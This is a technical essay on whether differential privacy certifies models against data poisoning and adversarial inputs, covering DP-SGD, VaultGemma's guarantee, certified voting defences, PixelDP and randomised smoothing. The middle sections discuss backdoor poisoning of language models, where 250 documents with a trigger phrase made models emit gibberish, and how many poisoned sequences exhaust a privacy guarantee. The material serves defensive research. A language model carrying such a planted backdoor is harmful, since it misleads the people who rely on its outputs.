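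They conclude that differential privacy is not itself a defence, and that clipping probably explains much of the resistance others had observed in DP-SGD. But the evidence for clipping is mixed. It beat ordinary training in 45 to 60 percent of cases at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4, and usually did worse at 0.05. The experiments tested noise and clipping separately, but not together.

Oprea and Jagielski acknowledge contrary results. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, Sun and coauthors found in 2019 that adding noise gave more protection than clipping alone. Du and coauthors found that year that private training helped to detect anomalies and hidden triggers in much larger models. Noise may affect training differently in neural networks than in linear models, so the question remains open for large networks.

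Poisoning attacks can also test a privacy claim. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used them to measure how private DP-SGD is in practice. For example, if altering one record raises the probability of an outcome from 1 to 20 percent, a pure privacy guarantee must have an ε of at least ln 20, or about 3. An attack that succeeds more often than the claimed ε allows would prove the claim false.

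### VaultGemma and the 250 documents

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, from scratch with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) give its privacy guarantee in *VaultGemma* as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 · 10^-10 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The group-privacy formula turns this pair into a limit on what poisoning can do. If a model trained on clean data would never show a behaviour, altering 12 sequences can raise the probability of that behaviour to at most 46 percent. At 13 sequences, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. For a behaviour that clean training produces once in a million runs, the bound already exceeds 1 at 7 sequences.

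Gaussian differential privacy gives a less pessimistic estimate. Its parameter μ is the distance between the means of the two normal distributions in its definition. A mechanism with parameter μ satisfies (ε,δ)-differential privacy when

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. Solving for VaultGemma's figures gives μ ≈ 0.33. For k altered sequences the distance is kμ, which is about 4 for 12 sequences and 83 for 250. A behaviour with probability β on clean data then has probability at most Φ(Φ^(-1)(β) + kμ).

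| Altered sequences | Direct formula, β = 0 | Direct formula, β = 10^-6 | Gaussian DP, β = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0003% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 46% | void | 22% |
| 20 | void | void | 97% |
| 250 | void | void | practically 100% |

The Gaussian column is only an illustration, because a single pair (ε,δ) does not determine the whole privacy curve and DP-SGD on random batches does not follow a Gaussian curve exactly. Sinha and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing by one blanked-out sequence, so swapping a clean sequence for a poisoned one counts as two changes. This halves the number of swaps each row covers.

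In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model when training is not private. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to make them produce gibberish in response to the trigger.

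The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the extra data did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. In smaller experiments that continued training an existing model, further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor.

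VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is defined per sequence, not per document. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. Google's training mixture could repeat a document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts separately for privacy. Seven copies of every poisoned document would fill almost 2,900 sequences. The direct guarantee nearly runs out at 12 sequences, which hold only about seven poisoned documents.

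Clipping and noise might stop a backdoor even when the guarantee is void, but Souly and colleagues did not test private models. There is still reason to expect limited protection, because private training has to learn patterns that many records share, and a few hundred documents with the same trigger form such a pattern.

To cover 410 sequences as tightly as it now covers 12, VaultGemma would need a μ of about 0.01, one thirty-fourth of the present value. Even the present level of privacy lowers the model's performance. VaultGemma scores 11 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40 percent for a non-private Gemma model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues estimate that it is about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

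### Certificates for individual predictions

A certified defence proves that a particular prediction would stay the same under any permitted poisoning. Private training can provide such a proof if the analyst trains many models on the same data, each with fresh randomness, and takes a vote among them. The privacy guarantee limits how far altered records can shift each label's share of the votes. The prediction is certified if the leading label would still win after the largest possible shift.

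*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this method to DP-SGD. It uses the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, rather than a single (ε, δ) pair. The paper also corrects a 2023 certificate by Shijie Liu and coauthors, which omitted the case where several altered records land in the same batch and move the gradient sum together.

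The experiments fine-tuned a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. The noise in each step was three times the clipping threshold, and each photograph had a 1 in 391 chance of being in a batch. By the paper's Gaussian approximation, adding or removing one photograph shifts the outcome of eight passes through the data by μ ≈ 0.048. If 90 percent of the models vote for a label, k additions or removals cannot overturn its majority while kμ stays below 1.28. The vote is therefore safe against 26 additions or removals, or 0.05 percent of the training set. With VaultGemma's μ, the same vote would be safe against only three altered sequences, and Google would have to train the model many times to hold the vote.

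A simpler method without privacy noise can do better on the same vote. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. Adding or removing one record affects only one model. With 100 parts and a 90 to 10 vote, the result is therefore safe against 39 such changes. But the models may agree less often, because each is trained on only a hundredth of the data.

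*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies robustness against larger attacks by randomising the data instead of the training algorithm. Each model trains on a small random sample of the records, with noise added to the images and sometimes to the labels. If 2 percent of the records are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains about two of them, however large the full dataset is. The certificate uses the same mathematics as a privacy profile, including the Gaussian formula above, but training does not have to be private.

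Rose and Oprea report certified accuracy above 45 percent for telling handwritten 1s from 7s with 2 percent of the training images poisoned. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and that no permitted attack can change. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set certified no test images when more than 0.5 percent of the training images were poisoned. But 45 percent is a weak result for a two-class problem, because a classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "1" would be certified on about half the images.

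The result also assumes that the attacker changes each image only slightly, by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, and keeps the training labels correct. In a related test on all ten digits, limiting the changes to a distance of 2 gave almost no benefit. The defence also takes a lot of computation, since the handwriting experiments used 10,000 models for each vote.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses linear and quadratic approximations instead of voting to track the possible effects of altered data through several training steps. The same framework also covers privacy and the removal of training records.

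### Why robust mean estimation does not carry over

Robust mean estimators tolerate a constant fraction of bad records, far more than group privacy covers, but their proofs rely on facts that have no counterpart for a neural network. For a normal distribution, the proofs bound the distance between the estimate and the one true mean. A network has no single true parameter vector, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. Averaging the two equivalent parameter vectors can also give a much worse network.

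Robust estimators also require a description of clean data. The filter in PRIME can detect a cluster of bad records because the expected variance of clean records in each direction is known. Nobody has a comparable description of web text, which contains many rare but genuine patterns. A few hundred documents in an unusual format may be poison or the only examples of something the model should learn.

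Part of the theory does apply within training. At each step, the average gradient over clean data is a well-defined mean, and the trimmed gradients of Wang and colleagues estimate it robustly. But trimming reduced accuracy on clean images.

The usual definition of error can also miss a backdoor. At a contamination level of 0.00016 percent, a robust mean of normal data would be almost exactly right. The poisoned language models also wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent, so a test on clean text could find little wrong with them. The damage appears only on inputs that are absent from clean data, so a bound on average error over clean data doesn't cover it. Group privacy covers those inputs because it applies to every property of the trained model, including its response to a trigger that nobody has thought to test.

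## Can differential privacy certify a classifier against adversarial inputs?

Differential privacy can certify a classifier against small adversarial changes to its input, but only when the privacy guarantee covers the features of that input rather than the training records.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained classifier mislabels it. In a standard example, a small sticker makes a self-driving car's network classify a stop sign as a yield sign. Unlike poisoning, the attack does not change the training data.

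### Two kinds of neighbour

In private training, neighbours are two training sets that differ in one record, and the output is a trained model. For adversarial examples, neighbours are two inputs to the same trained model, x and x + v for some small v, and the output is a label.

The first kind of privacy implies nothing about the second. For example, a learner A can ignore its training set S and always return the same classifier f. For any set T of classifiers, Pr[A(S) ∈ T] is then 1 if T contains f and 0 otherwise, whatever S is. A therefore satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0, however easy f is to fool.

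A learner that returns the image network Inception-v3 for every new training set is perfectly private with respect to that set, but the network is still easy to fool. Inception-v3 is a useful classifier that correctly labels 77.5 percent of test photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attack of Euclidean length 0.5, such as changing 100 pixel values by 0.05 each, cuts its accuracy to 11 percent.

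Robustness to adversarial inputs doesn't imply privacy either. A learner could return a classifier that gives every input the same label and stores a copy of the training data in an unused part of its parameters. No adversarial input can change the label, but anyone who downloads the model can read the data.

In practice, networks trained with DP-SGD tend to be less robust to adversarial inputs than the same networks trained without privacy, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025). *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, because its bound on the loss under attack includes a term that grows with the privacy noise.

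### PixelDP

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats a single input as the database and its pixels as the records. In its method, PixelDP, two images are neighbours if their difference has size at most L in a chosen norm. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values, the 2-norm is the Euclidean length of the difference, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute change to any one value.

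A noise layer near the start of the network provides the privacy. For attacks of 2-norm L, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL/ε, for ε ≤ 1,

where Δ is the most that the layers before the noise can stretch a change to the input. If the noise goes directly onto the pixels, Δ = 1. With L = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, σ is then about 0.25, a quarter of the full range of a pixel value.

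Anything computed from a private output is also private, so the layers after the noise can have any form, provided they never use the original image again. Lecuyer and colleagues could therefore add the noise in a small separate network that reconstructs images and passes them to Inception-v3. Adding noise after the first layer also works, but training must then keep Δ fixed. Otherwise the network learns to enlarge its signals until the noise no longer matters.

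The network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and PixelDP chooses the label with the highest expected score over the noise. For neighbouring images x and x′, the expected score of any label k satisfies

E[y_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[y_k(x′)] + δ.

The proof is the same as for an attacker's expected cost under poisoning. Because a score is at most 1, the slack adds at most δ.

Let p_A be the highest expected score at x and p_B the second highest. The prediction is the same for every neighbour x′ if

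p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The proof has three steps:

1. By the stability inequality, the leading label's expected score at x′ is at least e^(−ε)(p_A − δ).
2. By the condition on p_A, this is more than e^(−ε)(e^(2ε)p_B + e^ε δ), which equals e^ε p_B + δ.
3. By the stability inequality with x and x′ exchanged, every other label's expected score at x′ is at most e^ε p_B + δ, so the leading label stays ahead.

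With two labels, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the leading score must exceed about 0.903. A δ of 0.05 would be far too large to protect people's records, but it is acceptable here because it can shift an expected score by at most 0.05, and the condition already allows for that shift.

There is no formula for a large network's expected scores, so PixelDP estimates them by averaging many noisy runs and uses confidence bounds in place of p_A and p_B. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 runs, which raised the prediction time from 0.01 to 0.42 seconds.

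Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets. The table gives accuracy on unattacked images when the noise is designed to withstand attacks of 2-norm L.

| Dataset | No defence | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 77.5% | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 78.6% | 62.4% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 70.9% |
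| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.3% | 93.1% | 79.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.2% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy (the share of test images with a correct and certified label) was 59 percent for attacks of 2-norm up to 0.09 with the L = 0.1 network, and 40 percent for attacks up to 0.2 with the L = 0.3 network. These were the first certified results on a dataset of that size. An attack of 2-norm 0.09 can change one pixel value by 23 levels out of 255, or 100 values by about two levels each.

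The L = 0.1 network resisted attacks much better than its certificates guaranteed. It still labelled more than 60 percent of ImageNet images correctly under the strongest attack that Lecuyer and colleagues tried, at a 2-norm of 0.5. Either a stronger attack existed or the certificates underestimated the network's robustness.

### A tight certificate

The certificate was indeed too pessimistic, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved. Randomised smoothing, their name for the method, adds Gaussian noise to the image, runs any base classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Let p_A and p_B now be the probabilities of the two most common labels. The prediction cannot change under any attack of 2-norm less than

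R = (σ/2) · (Φ^(-1)(p_A) − Φ^(-1)(p_B)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

In the proof, we look for the base classifier most vulnerable to attack. An attack v of length r moves the centre of the noisy copies from x to x + v. Of all the classifiers that give label A to a fraction p_A of the copies around x, the most vulnerable is the one that gives A to the fewest copies around x + v.

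This is a problem in hypothesis testing. Like a classifier, a test for whether a noisy image came from x or from x + v divides the space of images into two regions. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test compares the ratio of the two probability densities with a threshold. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the images at that threshold form a flat boundary perpendicular to v. The worst classifier therefore gives label A to every image on the side of such a boundary that v points away from.

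Under this classifier, the probability of A at x + v is Φ(Φ^(-1)(p_A) − r/σ). By the same argument, the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ^(-1)(p_B) + r/σ). A's probability exceeds this bound as long as r < R.

Certifying a radius larger than R requires more information about the base classifier than p_A and p_B. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has exactly these probabilities at x, but the perturbation changes its smoothed prediction.

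With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the smoothing radius is 0.64. The PixelDP certificate, with the best choice of ε and δ, gives only 0.195.

Most of this gap comes from PixelDP's noise formula, which overstates the δ that Gaussian noise requires. With the exact δ, the same certificate reaches a radius of 0.52. The rest of the gap comes from treating the fall in the leading score and the rise in the runner-up's score as separate events. With two labels, the scores add up to 1, so bounding the runner-up's score is enough.

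The privacy inequality itself is tight. At a radius of 0.64, this noise satisfies (ε,δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.27. The runner-up's probability can then rise from 0.1 to at most e^0.82 · 0.1 + 0.27, or about 0.5, which is where the label could change. PixelDP's formula gives a δ above 1 for the same noise and ε, so it provides no guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP because their proof does not use differential privacy. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) derived the same radius from Gaussian differential privacy, which describes privacy directly through hypothesis tests. For two images at distance r, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = r/σ, so the earlier bound for poisoned training sequences applies with r/σ in place of kμ.

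### What smoothing achieved on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues certified a standard 50-layer network on 500 ImageNet test images. With σ = 0.25, accuracy was 67 percent without an attack, and certified accuracy was 49 percent at a radius of 0.5. Raising σ to 1 allowed certificates with larger radii, but accuracy without an attack fell to 44 percent, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was only 12 percent.

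Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the analyst can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 that is 0.95, so no image can have a certified radius of 1, however robust the classifier is.

Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image and was correct 65 percent of the time. The classifier abstained on another 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this rule by changing an image just inside the certified radius, which leaves the label the same but brings the vote so near a tie that the classifier often abstains.

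### Defences with several steps

An attacker who may change every pixel value by a small amount is harder to certify against. If each of d values can change by r, the attack can have Euclidean length (2-norm) r√d. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √d is 388, so a 2-norm radius of 0.64 covers a change of only 0.0016 to each value, less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. Other researchers have proved that the factor √d is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

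Lyu and colleagues reduce its effect by looking at the image twice:

1. Add noise to the image, and use the noisy copy to predict a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask, and add fresh noise in proportion to the mask's Euclidean length.
3. Combine the two noisy images and classify the result.

If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and sets the rest to 0, the longest possible attack on the masked image is half as long as on the full image. Half the noise then gives the same guarantee and leaves the remaining pixels clearer for the classifier.

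The mask depends on the image, so an attack on the image can alter the mask. Some earlier defences chose the amount of noise from the image but certified the prediction as if that amount were fixed. Noise scaled to local sensitivity fails to protect privacy for a similar reason. Lyu and colleagues avoid the error with a composition theorem that covers steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. Two steps with parameters μ₁ and μ₂ together satisfy Gaussian differential privacy with μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²). If each step uses √2 times as much noise as ordinary smoothing, the combined μ is the same as for one step of ordinary smoothing.

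The gain depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 photographs on larger, distracting backgrounds. At the largest image size and σ = 1, accuracy without an attack was 56.3 percent, 15 points above the best alternative. They also tested whether classifiers could tell if the mouth was slightly open in photographs of faces. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy against changes of 0.004 to every value rose from 45.0 to 79.3 percent.

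On unmodified ImageNet images, certified accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points. Certifying one small image took about 26 seconds instead of 12. The mask also does not help against attacks limited in 2-norm, because an attacker can put the whole change into pixels the mask keeps.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the idea to many steps. The method starts from pure noise and reconstructs the input with a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns noise into images. Some steps use a noisy view of the real image as a guide. The method uses Gaussian differential privacy to add up how much these views reveal, and a privacy filter keeps the total below a limit fixed in advance, even though each step depends on the previous ones.

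### Certified accuracy in 2026

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several certificates on CIFAR-10 for attacks measured in the 1-norm. All the networks below were trained on noisy images, except possibly those in the last row.

| Noise and certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, PixelDP bound | 55.7% | 33.2% | 6.4% |
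| Laplace noise, bound from 2020 | 60.4% | 38.8% | 7.1% |
| Uniform noise, bound from 2020 | 69.8% | 59.4% | 29.2% |
| Uniform noise, Laplace-bridged method | 86.1% | 85.0% | 81.0% |

Results improve steadily over the first three rows, and most of the gain at large radii comes from a different noise distribution. Training matters as much as the bound. Without noisy training images, the PixelDP bound certified an accuracy of 10.6 percent at a radius of 0.5, about the same as guessing.

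The last row is not directly comparable with the others because the Laplace-bridged method calculates the effect of noise on a linear approximation of the network near each image. This is nearly ten times faster than ordinary certification, but a certificate for the approximation covers the real network only if the approximation error is controlled. The method's certified accuracy barely falls between radii 0.5 and 3, which is a reason for caution.

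A competing approach avoids noise by building networks whose outputs provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales this approach to networks with billions of parameters, criticizes smoothing because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1 percent, and because certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. Lowering the chance of error requires even more runs.

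Smoothing is hard to extend to language models because text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel. Replacing even one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Lecuyer and colleagues suggested applying PixelDP to word frequencies, which are numeric but discard word order.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also works with numbers instead of text. It adds noise to measurements of network traffic before a detector based on a language model classifies them. In tests with attacks built against a simpler model, the detector's measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap may arise because measured robustness covers only traffic the detector classified correctly before the attack. The certificate does not cover changes to a prompt's wording.

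### Outside the certificate

Many realistic attacks look minor to a person but are large in every certified norm. A sticker that turns 1,000 black pixels white changes 3,000 colour values by 1 each, which gives a 2-norm of about 55, while the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results was 3. Rotating a photograph slightly can also change many pixel values by large amounts without changing what it shows.

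The noise in smoothing hides small changes to a test image but does not hide the training data. Some defences against adversarial examples make privacy worse. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, can increase the influence of individual examples on the model. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites tests of six common defences, all of which made it easier to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

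A model that must keep its training data private and resist adversarial inputs therefore needs two separate guarantees. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combines private training with a PixelDP-style certificate for predictions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* covers neighbouring training sets and neighbouring inputs in a single certificate, because a backdoor attacker may alter the training data and later add a trigger to the input.
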